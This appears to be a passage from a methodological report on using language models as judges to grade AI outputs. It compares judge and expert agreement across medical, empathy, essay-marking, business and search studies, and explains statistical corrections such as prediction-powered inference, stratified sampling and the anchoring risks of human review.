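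Few published studies focus on the harder criteria. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies and found that judges often agreed moderately or strongly with experts in the studies that compared them. But only five of the 54 studies on clinical decisions dealt mainly with safety and quality, and only four of the 24 on medical knowledge dealt with bias, fairness or robustness. A hospital that relied on the typical result would be applying it to criteria that few of the studies had examined.

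### Empathy, from 0.17 to 0.86

Agreement can also vary widely within one subject. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, studied 200 conversations in which one person describes a problem and another offers support. Three experts, a group of crowdworkers and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the conversations on 21 criteria from four rubrics. The table gives weighted kappas for five of the criteria. The first column of figures shows the median for the three pairs of experts.

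| Criterion | Two experts | Judge and experts | Crowd and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Gives practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Shows understanding by paraphrasing | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Stays relevant | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Dismisses the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The judge does best on criteria that can be checked directly in the text, such as whether a reply contains a question that invites the other person to go on. Dismissal is harder to spot because a dismissive remark can sound friendly. When one supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different", the experts marked the remark as dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone has, but one crowdworker thought it validated the person's emotions.

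Comparing the judge with the median of three experts favours the judge, but it still fell far below the experts on dismissal, where its kappa was 0.17. Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) reports that models judge empathy almost as well as experts. That is a fair description of the median criterion, where the judge's kappa was 0.60, but a helpline that wanted to catch harmful replies would care most about dismissal.

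Counting the criteria on which a judge succeeds can mislead too. One of the four rubrics asks separately whether a reply would make someone feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen. The experts' grades on these questions overlapped so much that Kumar and colleagues doubt it is useful to separate them. Success on all six therefore probably amounts to success on one criterion.

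The experts also may not be the right people for the judge to match. On six criteria, the researchers had ratings from the people who had sought support. The crowdworkers' median kappa with those people was 0.33, and the experts' was 0.11. This may be because people seeking support and crowdworkers both tend to give generous ratings. But if the helpline wants to know whether callers feel understood, a judge that reproduces the experts' grades may not measure that.

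### Marks that are too close together or too far apart

Universities need to mark each essay correctly, which is harder than getting the average right. OpRaise, a project led by the University of Cambridge, published a report on AI marking in May 2026. According to the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал, the researchers had models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mark 761 psychology essays from three British universities. The models agreed with the lecturers in 35% to 65% of cases, with the highest agreement at Cambridge and the lowest at Manchester Metropolitan. To judge how bad 35% is, a department would need to know how often two of its own lecturers agree.

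The models pulled marks towards the middle. An essay that a lecturer gave 75 typically got a few points less from the models, and one that a lecturer gave 50 got a few points more. The average mark for a year group might therefore be about right even though the strongest and weakest students got the wrong marks. The models also rewarded length, a wide vocabulary and complex sentences more than the lecturers did.

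In principle, a department could stretch the marks back out. Suppose that a lecturer's mark h corresponds on average to a judge's mark m:

m = 62 + 0.7(h − 62)

The judge then gives about 71 where the lecturer gives 75, and about 54 where the lecturer gives 50. Reversing the formula restores the averages, but dividing by 0.7 also makes the judge's random errors 43% larger. If its marks scattered by 4 points around the line, the corrected marks would scatter by nearly 6. British degree classes are mostly ten points wide, so many essays would get the wrong class. The correction also doesn't help a good student who writes short, plain sentences.

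Judges don't always compress scores. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the company Sovrano AI, gave six models 413 business problems of the kind that European executives face. Experts and the judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, both graded every answer on a general rubric from 1 to 5 and on a checklist written for that problem.

| Model | Rubric, experts | Rubric, judge | Checklist, experts | Checklist, judge |
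|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

On the rubric, the best and worst models' scores differed by 1.82 points when the judge graded and by 1.10 when the experts did. On the checklist, the judge graded every model more strictly than the experts did. Yet the judge's rankings of the answers to each problem agreed more closely with a single expert's rankings (Kendall's tau of 0.47 to 0.51) than two experts' rankings did with each other (0.34 to 0.43).

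Arnal and colleagues conclude that automatic measures fall short of human evaluation on such problems. Their figures support a narrower conclusion, because the judge ranked all six models in the same order as the experts on both measures. A company could have used that ranking to choose a model, but the judge's scores would have misled it about what share of its problems the model could handle, since an answer had to meet 60% of the checklist to count as a solution.

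### The case for replacing the raters

The case for leaving people out altogether is stronger than these failures suggest, because human grading is expensive and slow. In the Rwandan study, clinicians earned $9.17 for each answer they graded, while Claude, the most expensive model judge, cost about 12 cents, a 75-fold difference even in Kinyarwanda. Grading all 3,000 answers once would cost about $27,500 with clinicians and $360 with Claude. The EuroExec experts needed around five hours for each problem and more than 4,000 hours in total. They can't easily repeat that work for each new model, and without updates, a human evaluation soon describes models that few people still use.

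Judges are also more consistent. When the Rwandan study's judges regraded the same answers, their kappa with their own earlier grades averaged 0.90. People also have biases that a judge may not share. The clinicians' odds of giving a higher score were 2.65 times as high for answers from fellow clinicians, a stronger preference than any judge showed for its own model family. Both the clinicians' and the judges' preferences may partly reflect better answers.

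The alternative to a judge is often a crowdworker, not an expert. In the empathy study, the crowdworkers' median kappa with the experts was 0.33, about half the judge's. Crowdworkers on one rubric didn't match the experts even after an hour of training. Where experts are too scarce to grade much and crowdworkers are careless or untrained, a judge may be the best available substitute for expert grading.

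Williams and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about human grades. They use clinicians as the standard because medical questions often have no agreed correct answer. When a judge disagrees with the clinicians, it may have made a mistake or noticed something they missed, and the agreement figures are the same either way. This is a good reason to examine disagreements individually, though it doesn't justify trusting the judge.

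### Search engines and the judge as a ceiling

People who evaluate search engines debate whether language models can replace human assessors entirely. In the usual test, assessors read the documents that several systems return for a query and label each one relevant or not. Evaluators then use these labels to score every system. In 2024, Upadhyay and colleagues argued that a language model could write the labels instead, because the systems would rank in nearly the same order. The EuroExec ranking is a similar result from outside search.

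Ian Soboroff, who works on search evaluation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, objects that a judge used in this way limits what the test can measure. Suppose that librarians would call 20 documents relevant to a query, and the judge accepts 16 of those plus four that the librarians would reject. A system that returns exactly the librarians' 20 documents scores 80%, because four of them are missing from the judge's answer key, while a system that copies the judge scores 100%. The better system gets the lower score, and no further improvement can raise it.

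The two positions can be reconciled. Most systems perform well below the judge's level, so its mistakes affect them about equally and leave their order unchanged. The objection applies to the best systems, which are closest to the judge's level and are usually the ones people most want to compare. Systems that use a language model to reorder their results make the problem worse, since they may share the judge's mistakes. A team could use the judge to narrow forty systems to five and then have people label documents for those five.

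Human assessors also set a ceiling, since a system that understood relevance better than they did would lose marks. But if relevance means usefulness to a person who is searching, human judgments are much closer to what the test is meant to measure. Another assessor can also challenge a human label. If a single model judge supplies every label, nobody can find its mistakes without bringing human assessors back.

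### What happens to local and minority standards

When one judge replaces many raters, differences between the raters' standards no longer affect the results. A student's mark, for example, no longer depends on which lecturer grades the essay. But a single judge's consistent errors don't average out. Suppose each lecturer's habits raise or lower a student's marks by about 4 points. If 24 different lecturers each mark one of the student's 24 essays, the typical effect on the final average is 4/√24, or about 0.8 points. If one judge marks them all and takes 4 points off each for plain sentences, the final average is 4 points too low.

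The OpRaise researchers warn that heavy reliance on AI marking would homogenise assessment and undervalue the most brilliant work. The low agreement at Manchester Metropolitan might mean that the models' standard was closer to Cambridge's than to Manchester Metropolitan's. It might also be due to the distribution of marks, since agreement is easier when most essays deserve similar marks. Either way, passing tests at one university isn't enough to justify using a judge to mark at another.

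Adding more judges doesn't restore the missing standards. In the Rwandan study, mean kappa was 0.53 between pairs of judges, higher than between pairs of clinicians and more than twice as high as between a judge and a clinician. The local hospital and health authorities had picked the clinicians to represent frontline practice. If the five judges had replaced them, all five would have reported almost no demographic bias, and their agreement would have seemed to confirm that result.

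Replacing human raters with a model also removes the evidence that people disagree about a criterion. Suppose a tenth of borrowers have no fixed address and find the chatbot's advice on membership insulting, while everyone else finds it helpful. A varied group of raters will disagree about this advice, and someone can ask why. A single model judge gives one verdict, most likely the majority's, so the librarians have no reason to look further.

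### A procedure for each criterion

The librarians can take each criterion in their rubric through the same steps:

1. **Separate it from the others.** Give it its own grade. If the human grades on two criteria nearly always move together, merge them.
2. **Look for something that can settle it.** This may be a page of the library's rules or a plain feature of the text. "Names the right desk" is easier to settle than "is helpful", so reword the criterion in that direction if it still covers what matters.
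3. **Measure how well the raters agree on it.** If they agree poorly, find out why before testing any judge.
4. **Test the judge on known failures.** Repeat the leniency test with replies that people failed on this criterion, and check that the judge's grades vary.
5. **Compare it with a single rater.** The alternative annotator test is one way to do this. Repeat the comparison for every language and every group of borrowers that the judge will affect.
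6. **Choose the use.** The judge may grade single replies, or it may only help to estimate averages and rank chatbots, or it may have no part in the criterion.

The librarians should set the share of failures they can tolerate missing before they see the judge's results, or they will be tempted to accept whatever it achieves. The cost of a missed failure gives a rough guide. If the grade decides whether a reply goes out, the judge is worth using alone when

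p(mⱼ − mₕ)L < cₕ − cⱼ

Here p is the share of replies that are bad, mⱼ and mₕ are the shares of those that the judge and a person miss, L is the loss from each miss, and cⱼ and cₕ are the costs of a grade from the judge and from a person. Suppose that 10% of the library's replies are bad, the judge misses 43% of them, a librarian misses 10%, and each miss costs $5 in staff time. The judge's extra misses then cost about 17 cents per reply, so using the judge makes sense if it saves a dollar per reply on grading.

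Suppose only 2% of medical advice answers are dangerous, but each missed one does $5,000 of harm. With the same miss rates, the judge's extra mistakes cost $33 per answer, far more than the $9 a Rwandan clinician earned per grade. The calculation averages over everyone, so the librarians should repeat it for any group that would bear most of the harm.

The table lists the conditions for letting the judge grade single replies. People should keep grading any criterion that meets a condition in the last column, although the judge may still help estimate an average.

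| Condition | The judge may grade | People should grade |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable or contested criterion | A document or a plain feature of the text settles it, such as the correct opening hours. | The verdict depends on whose standards count, such as whether a reply is fair to borrowers without an address. |
| The judge's own competence | It catches most known failures in the language and setting where it will work. | It gives nearly every reply the same grade, or it couldn't answer the question itself and has no reference answer. |
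| Cost of a missed failure | The harm is small, or someone will notice and correct it soon. | The harm is serious or permanent, or falls mostly on one group. |
| Human-human agreement | Raters agree well, and the judge agrees with one rater about as well as another rater does. | Raters still disagree after the team has clarified the wording. |

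## Estimating the human verdict from few human grades and many judge scores

The librarians can grade only a small sample of the chatbot's replies, and that sample may by chance be better or worse than the rest. Prediction-powered inference estimates the average human grade by combining a few human grades with many judge scores, so a judge can help even if it makes too many mistakes to grade individual replies.

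Angelopoulos and colleagues published the method in *Science* in 2023. Researchers had used an essentially equivalent one in 2018 to correct older metrics such as BLEU, but it made human grades only about 10% more efficient, as Dorner, Nastl and Hardt note in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024). The hypothetical library used the simplest form of the method when it subtracted eight points from its judge's 90% pass rate.

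### The estimate, step by step

In the test on 100 answers, the librarians passed 70% and the judge passed 80%. Suppose the librarians drew those answers at random, and the judge has also scored 1,000 answers that nobody graded, passing 82% of them. The librarians can then proceed as follows:

1. Take the judge's pass rate on the ungraded answers, which is 82%.
2. Work out the average correction on the graded answers, which is the human pass rate minus the judge's, or −10 points.
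3. Add the two to get 72%.

This calculation relies fully on the judge's scores. The librarians can rely on them less by multiplying each score by a weight, λ:

θ̂ = λs̄₂ + (ȳ − λs̄₁)

Here ȳ is the average human grade on the graded answers, s̄₁ is the judge's average on the same answers, and s̄₂ is its average on the ungraded ones. The formula is equivalent to ȳ + λ(s̄₂ − s̄₁), where the second term is the judge's contribution. The judge passed 80% of the sample and 82% of the rest, so the librarians' sample was probably slightly worse than the rest, and the estimate rises a little above their average of 70%.

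The best weight is the one that gives the estimate the smallest variance. With n graded and m ungraded answers, the variance is

Var(θ̂) = Var(y − λs)/n + λ²Var(s)/m

where y and s are the human grade and the judge's score for a single answer, counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. The weight that minimises it is

λ* = Cov(y, s) / [(1 + n/m) Var(s)] = 0.11 / (1.1 × 0.16) = 0.625

The covariance is 0.11 because both passed 67% of the answers, when unrelated grades would have given 0.70 × 0.80, or 56%.

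| Method | Estimate | 95% margin (points) | Human grades it is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 70% | ±9.0 | 100 |
| Weight 1 | 72% | ±8.0 | 127 |
| Weight 0.625 | 71% | ±7.4 | 149 |

The last column shows how many random human grades would give the same precision without a judge. At the best weight, 1,000 judge scores are equivalent to 49 human grades. This saves useful time if a librarian needs several minutes to grade each answer, but the margin of error is still wide.

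The judge's scores don't have to be on the same scale as the human grades, because the weight converts one to the other. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) point out in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that the weight can be negative, so even a judge whose scores tend to fall as people's scores rise can reduce the number of human grades needed.

### Why a biased judge doesn't bias the estimate

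If the librarians draw the graded answers at random, the judge's average on them will equal its average on the ungraded answers over many draws. The two judge terms in the formula then cancel, leaving the average human grade. This works for any fixed weight and any judge. If a judge passed every answer, the estimate at weight 1 would be 100% plus a correction of −30 points, which is the librarians' 70%. A bad judge makes the estimate less precise, but doesn't make it systematically too high or too low.

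The random draw is essential. Suppose the librarians grade only replies that borrowers complained about, and pass 50% of them, while the judge passes 80% of the same replies. The correction would be −30 points and the estimate 52%, because the judge's average error on its worst cases would be applied to every reply.

The librarians need grades that they didn't use to tune the judge, just as they did when testing it. Otherwise the correction might shrink to −2 points while the judge remained ten points too generous elsewhere, and they would report 80%. Arawjo (2026) warns in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that even informal changes, such as reading a few disagreements and adjusting the prompt, have this effect.

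### Correcting by the judge's two error rates

An older correction comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen used it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If q₁ is the share of good answers that the judge passes and q₀ is the share of bad answers that it fails, its overall pass rate is

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

where θ is the human pass rate. Solving for θ gives

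θ̂ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1) = (0.82 + 0.567 − 1) / (0.567 + 0.957 − 1) ≈ 0.74

The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often. The library's judge has a J of 0.52.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this correction amounts to prediction-powered inference with a weight of 1/J. For the library, the weight is 1.9, about three times the best weight. The margin of error is about ±13 points, so the library's 100 human grades are only as informative as about 49 would be without the judge. If the graded answers are a random sample of the chatbot's own, the librarians would get a more precise estimate from the human grades alone than from this correction.

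The method is attractive because the librarians could reuse the error rates. If the judge passes the same share of good answers and the same share of bad ones whichever chatbot wrote them, the librarians can measure both rates once and then estimate any new chatbot's pass rate without grading it. But if the rates differ between chatbots, the correction can make a comparison worse. The judge passes 70% of the bad replies from the fluent chatbot described earlier. The librarians would pass 65% of all that chatbot's replies, and the judge passes 87%. Correcting that 87% with error rates measured on the other chatbot gives 83%. The other chatbot's corrected pass rate is 70%, which is accurate, so the worse chatbot now leads by 13 points, up from seven in the judge's raw scores.

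Fiedler found the same in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from the exam collection MMLU-Pro, and two larger models judged the answers. Gemma 3 was in fact 4.8 points more accurate. The table gives the estimates of this lead, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
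| Shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Prediction-powered | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could hardly tell Gemma's good answers from its bad ones. Prediction-powered inference, with human grades for each model, at least picked the right winner, but it overestimated the lead by a factor of about three. Across four runs, two of which used twice as many human grades, three of the four intervals missed the true difference. The runs probably relied on many of the same graded answers, so one unlucky draw may explain all three misses.

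Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each system and distrusting shared error rates when the values differ. This check detects the failure in biology but misses a smaller one in maths. The two models were almost equally accurate in maths, and the intervals for the difference in J included zero, but the shared rates put Gemma 3 behind by 9 points with one judge and 6 with the other. The check also removes most of the saving in human grading, since it requires human grades for every system, and anyone who has those can use prediction-powered inference instead.

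*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds both error rates into the estimation itself and allows for judges that are more accurate on some kinds of output than others.

### Comparing two systems

To compare two chatbots, the librarians can apply the prediction-powered formula to the differences between them. For each question, y is one chatbot's human grade minus the other's, and s is the same difference in the judge's scores. Leniency that raises both chatbots' scores equally then cancels out. Gao and colleagues show that when the judge has scored many more answers than people have graded, the share of human grades saved is about the squared correlation between the human and judge differences. They also found, on six collections of machine translations, that having people grade both systems on the same inputs was usually more efficient than using separate inputs.

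Arawjo uses simulated data to show how much such a correction can change an estimate. A new instruction to write plainly improved an AI system's feedback by about 1.5 points out of 25, but it also made the feedback shorter, and the judge gave longer texts higher scores. On 60 pairs of outputs, the judge's scores showed almost no difference (−0.08 points). Correcting them with human grades for 15 of the pairs moved the estimate to +1.43, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The judge's scores had missed the improvement even though their intraclass correlation with the human grades was 0.83, which is excellent by the usual standard.

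High agreement with people can even make uncorrected judge scores more misleading. In Arawjo's simulations on scales of 1 to 5, tests on raw judge scores most often reported nonexistent differences between systems when the judge's agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90. The likely reason is that such a judge has little random error, so the tests can mistake a small, consistent bias towards one system for a real difference. The corrected tests kept the rate of false findings near the intended 5%.

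### How many human grades to plan for

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, treats the human grades as the quantity of interest and the judge's scores as auxiliary data, in a design with two stages. The judge first scores all N items. People then grade a random subset, and the researcher sets each item's probability of selection, πᵢ, in advance. The estimate of the average human grade is

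θ̂ = (1/N) Σ [fᵢ + (δᵢ/πᵢ)(yᵢ − fᵢ)]

fᵢ is the human grade predicted from the judge's score, yᵢ is the actual human grade, and δᵢ is 1 if a person graded the item and 0 otherwise. Every item contributes its prediction, and each graded item also contributes a correction. Dividing the correction by πᵢ makes it also account for items that nobody graded. For example, if people grade one in five of the replies that the judge failed, each correction among those replies counts five times.

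Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust because it is valid if either the predictions or the selection probabilities are right. In most studies with missing data, researchers have to guess both. Here they choose the selection probabilities themselves, so the estimate is valid however poor the judge is.

The design also shows how many human grades a study needs. Start with n*, the number that would be enough without a judge. Let R² be the squared correlation between the human grades and the predictions. If every item has the same chance of selection, Kim's formula can be rearranged to give the number of human grades needed with a judge:

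n = n*(1 − R²) / (1 − R²n*/N)

Suppose a study would need 200 human grades without a judge, and R² is 0.7. With judge scores for 2,000 items, the formula gives 60/0.93, or 65 human grades. If the researcher can collect 100 human grades, judge scores for 400 items are more than enough.

The number of human grades needed never falls below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 in this example, however many items the judge scores. The library's judge has an R² of only 0.36. To estimate the pass rate to within five points, the librarians would need about 323 human grades without the judge and about 207 if it scored all 40,000 of a month's replies. A better judge would save them more work than any number of extra scores from this one. An R² of 0.7 requires a correlation of about 0.84, and many judges don't come close to that. The best judge of health advice in the study of Indian languages had a correlation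 of 0.184 with people's grades, so using it would reduce the number of human grades needed by only about 3%.

The researcher has to estimate R² from a pilot study or earlier data, and an overestimate will leave the study with too few human grades. If R² turned out to be 0.5 in Kim's example, the 65 human grades would be worth about 126 instead of 200. The estimate would still be unbiased, but its margin of error would be about a quarter wider than planned.

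When the judge is better on some criteria than on others, people can grade more items where it is worse. Kim gives an example with 500 items in each of two groups, where R² is 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. The smallest design that matches 200 human grades uses 94, with 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. Kim contrasts this with a design that uses 150 and 45, mostly from the group where the judge is already good. Equal sampling from both groups is a fairer comparison, and it needs about 101 grades by the same formula. In Kim's comparisons with equal sampling, the saving from uneven sampling reached 12.9% when the judge was far better on one group, but barely passed 2% when the gap was moderate.

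### Why a judge may not beat twice the data

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on what any such method can save. They assume that grades are pass or fail, that people grade a random sample, and that the method is unbiased and uses nothing but the two sets of grades. Under these conditions, no method can multiply the value of the human grades by more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the human and judge grades. For the library's judge, this ceiling is 1.56. Even a million judge scores would make the 100 human grades worth no more than 156.

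They then considered a judge that is no better than the system it grades. In their theorem, such a judge agrees with people on at least half of the outputs, but no more often than people pass the outputs. In that case ρ² is at most one half, so adding the judge's scores helps at most as much as doubling the number of human grades.

The one half comes from comparing the judge's disagreements with the system's failures. If the judge agrees with people no more often than the system succeeds, it disagrees with them at least as often as the system fails. Its disagreements are the good outputs it fails and the bad outputs it passes. The system's failures are all the bad outputs, whether the judge fails or passes them. The bad outputs it passes are in both groups, so removing them shows that the judge fails at least as many good outputs as bad ones, which means at least half of its "fail" verdicts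 are wrong.

Now suppose that the judge at least catches every bad output, which is the best case. If it fails a share u of all outputs, and a share r of those really are bad, then

ρ² = r(1 − u) / (1 − ru) ≤ r ≤ 1/2

Missing some of the bad outputs would only lower ρ² further.

The library's judge doesn't meet the condition, because it agrees with the librarians on 84% of the answers and they pass only 70%. It still can't double the effective number of their grades, mainly because it passes so many bad answers. If the chatbot improved until the librarians passed 95% of its replies, and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the judge would fail 69 replies in every 1,000, and 41 of those would be good. The ceiling would then drop to about 1.25. A fixed judge therefore becomes less useful as systems improve, which is a problem for anyone testing the newest ones.

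A judge can agree with human graders most of the time and still not reduce the number of human grades needed. A judge that failed a random 5% of that improved chatbot's replies would agree with the librarians about 90% of the time, and its average pass rate would be exactly right, but its verdicts would carry no information about which replies were bad.

In experiments with models from 2023 and 2024, Dorner and colleagues found that the gain in effective sample size on exam questions and chat comparisons was below a factor of two, and often much smaller, except when the strongest models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of a plain pass or fail helped slightly.

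How widely the theorem applies depends on whether judging a task is as hard as doing it. On a two-choice exam question, a judge that can't answer correctly can't grade the answer either, so the limit applies directly to systems that surpass the judge. The library's judge has an easier task than the chatbot if it receives the right paragraph of the rules. Dorner and colleagues accept that the gain can exceed a factor of two when checking is much easier than answering, or when there is enough data to train a specialised judge. A related result allows a factor of up to four for a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system. People testing cheaper, weaker systems can also use a stronger model as the judge.

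### Using the judge's scores to choose the sample

The theorem assumes that every item is equally likely to get a human grade. A team can also use the judge's scores before grading starts, by grouping items with similar scores and drawing from each group in proportion to its size. This is called stratified sampling, and it prevents the sample from containing too many high-scoring items by chance. The team then averages the human grades in each group and weights each average by the group's share of all items, so the judge's scores affect the final average only through the grouping.

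In the library example, this method closely matches prediction-powered inference. The judge passed 900 of the 1,100 answers and failed 200. Among the graded answers, the librarians passed 67 of the 80 that the judge passed (83.75%) and 3 of the 20 that it failed (15%). Weighting those two rates by 900 and 200 gives 71.25%, the same estimate that prediction-powered inference gives at its best weight, because both methods use the same information when the judge only passes or fails answers.

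That overlap helps to explain the main finding of Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. They took collections that people had fully graded, revealed about a quarter of the grades to each method, and measured how far each method's estimate was from the average of all the grades. Three of the collections recorded which of two answers people preferred. The rest of the data came from 19 question-answering systems, whose answers people had checked against the cited evidence.

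Sampling without regard to the judge's scores gave a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher on the preference data than stratified sampling with ten score groups. For one question-answering system, the error was nearly three times as high. Once the sample was stratified, even the best possible linear correction, which requires knowing the ideal weights in advance, reduced the error by only 1.00% to 5.27%. Weights estimated from the available grades often gave no improvement. Without stratification, the same kinds of correction reduced the error on the preference data by about 4% to 38%.

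Liu and colleagues also tried giving more human grades to the groups where the judge's probabilities suggested that people's grades would vary most. This reduced the error for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems, by half in one case, but raised it by 72% for another system. In that system's highest-scoring group, the judge gave every answer a probability near 1 of being supported, so the rule cut the number of human grades from 25 to 5. But people had accepted only 77% of the answers in that group, so the rule removed human grades that were needed to find the judge's confident mistakes.

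More elaborate methods learn where the judge is unreliable as grading proceeds and use this to choose individual items for people to grade. One of them, RobustASI, beat its own uniform-sampling version on 18 of the 19 systems but beat plain stratified sampling on only four. It also exceeded its budget of human grades in about 48% of runs, because it controls only the expected number of grades.

These methods choose items to estimate an average. A library that sends doubtful replies to a librarian wants a decision on each one instead, and the resulting grades are a biased sample unless the library knows each reply's chance of selection and weights its grade accordingly.

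A better estimate for each system doesn't always lead to a better choice between systems. With 250 human grades per system, the uneven allocation estimated most systems more accurately than the proportional one, but it picked the best of the 19 in 97.2% of runs, compared with 99.1%. Liu and colleagues recommend that a team without relevant earlier grades start with proportional sampling from five to ten score groups, or fewer if its budget is small, and adopt a more complicated method only if it improves the result the team needs.

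### When there are very few human grades

In theory, prediction-powered inference with the best weight is at least as precise as human grades alone. But the team has to estimate that weight from the same human grades, and the estimate can be far off when there are very few of them. Arawjo cites work by Eyre and Madras, who found that the method then sometimes does worse than ignoring the judge. Arawjo's software does not report corrected results with fewer than 15 human grades, and Arawjo advises at least 30 for each system or condition.

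Arawjo's simulations also suggest how good a judge has to be before it is worth using. With 1,000 judge scores, using the judge was like having about 1.5 times as many human grades when ρ² was 0.4, and about 2.3 times as many when it was 0.6. At 0.2 the gain could be as little as 6%, and Arawjo advises against using a judge whose ρ² is below 0.2. For pass-or-fail grades, a ρ² of 0.4 corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.6, slightly above the 0.58 of the library's judge.

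Perfect agreement in a small sample causes a different problem. If a judge matches people on all 30 graded items, the correction is zero and appears to have no uncertainty, so the method treats the judge as flawless. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items for each condition, one where the judge is slightly too generous and one where it is slightly too strict, and disclosing them. The estimated bias remains zero, but the interval widens to account for errors that may not have appeared in the sample.

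Small groups can make the reported margin too narrow even when the estimate is sound. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, 100 human grades spread over 40 groups left 30 groups with only two grades each. Two pass-or-fail grades will often be identical, which makes the group seem to have no variation. One unbiased method used early grades to decide where to collect the rest. On the question-answering data, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 85% to 93% of the time. Its variance estimate was right on average, but was less than half the true figure in 27% to 46% of runs, depending on the system. A team can reduce this problem by merging small groups, and can test its intervals by repeatedly sampling from an older collection that people have graded in full.

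## Dividing the work between people and the judge

A borrower can't tell from an estimated average whether a particular reply is right. If the library needs a verdict on each reply, it can have its librarians and the judge work on the same replies. The ways of doing this differ in who goes first, what each sees of the other's work, and whose verdict stands when they disagree.

### Review after the judge

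In the simplest arrangement, the judge grades a reply, and a librarian sees the grade and confirms or changes it. This is quick because checking a grade takes less effort than choosing one. Its weakness is anchoring, in which seeing the judge's grade pulls the librarian's own grade toward it.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect with mock criminal cases. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain each read three cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. The witness statements in each case pointed clearly one way. Participants also saw an assessment, supposedly from an AI system, that was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. One group saw the assessment before giving their own verdict, and the other saw it afterward.

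In the third case, 66.2% of those who had not yet seen the wrong assessment gave the right verdict, compared with 36.8% of those who had. But only 25 of the 150 people asked to confirm or change the machine's assessment accepted the wrong answer. Another 58 gave the right one and 67 chose "medium", so anchoring mostly moved people partway towards the error.

Judging first didn't protect the final verdict either. After the second group saw the wrong assessment, the share with the right answer fell from 66.2% to 43.2%, not significantly better than the first group's 34.2% at the same step. An independent first verdict is therefore useful only if the library keeps it. Agudo and colleagues suggest that the person decide first, the AI system then offer a second opinion, and someone else examine any disagreement.

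In the second experiment, 260 people judged nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100. Seeing a wrong AI assessment first moved the average verdict 9 or 10 points in the wrong direction, while seeing a correct one moved it only 2 to 3.5 points toward the correct answer, which was not statistically significant. On those averages, the AI system would have to be right nearly four times in five to avoid doing net harm, but it was right in only two-thirds of the cases.

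The participants were lay people judging easy cases, so the effect may be larger or smaller for librarians who can look up the rules. Telling reviewers that the judge makes mistakes may help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that such a warning reduced the influence of a biased AI system on non-experts doing a simulated medical task.

### When the corrections go back to the judge

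Dietz warns in *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* that using reviewed grades to test or improve the judge contaminates the signal meant to correct it. A team might make this mistake because reviewed grades look like human grades. Dietz overstates Agudo and colleagues' result by describing it as blind agreement, but the warning also holds when reviewers are only partly anchored by the judge's grades.

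In the earlier test on 100 answers, the judge wrongly passed 13 and wrongly failed 3. Suppose a librarian had reviewed its grades instead of grading separately, and anchoring had led her to overturn only 6 of the 13 wrong passes, along with all 3 wrong fails. The same judge would look much better:

| | Separate grades | Reviewed grades |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the librarians | 84% | 91% |
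| Share of bad answers the judge passes | 43% | 26% |
| Judge's pass rate minus the librarians' | 10 points | 3 points |

If the team then added the reviewed answers to the judge's prompt as examples, the prompt would include seven bad answers marked as passes approved by a librarian. The next version of the judge would learn to pass similar answers, and the next reviewer would start from its more lenient grades. The library can still use review to fix individual replies, but it should take its examples and test items only from answers that librarians graded without seeing the judge's grades.

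### Approving a reason and approving a score

Review can also produce results that nobody can interpret. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three models graded 12 school science units on nine criteria and gave a reason for each score. Two science education experts then marked whether they agreed with each score and each reason. They approved 86.1% of the reasons but only 69.6% of the scores, according to a ZDNet Korea article partly produced by two language models. The article concludes that the models' explanations are more trustworthy than their scores.

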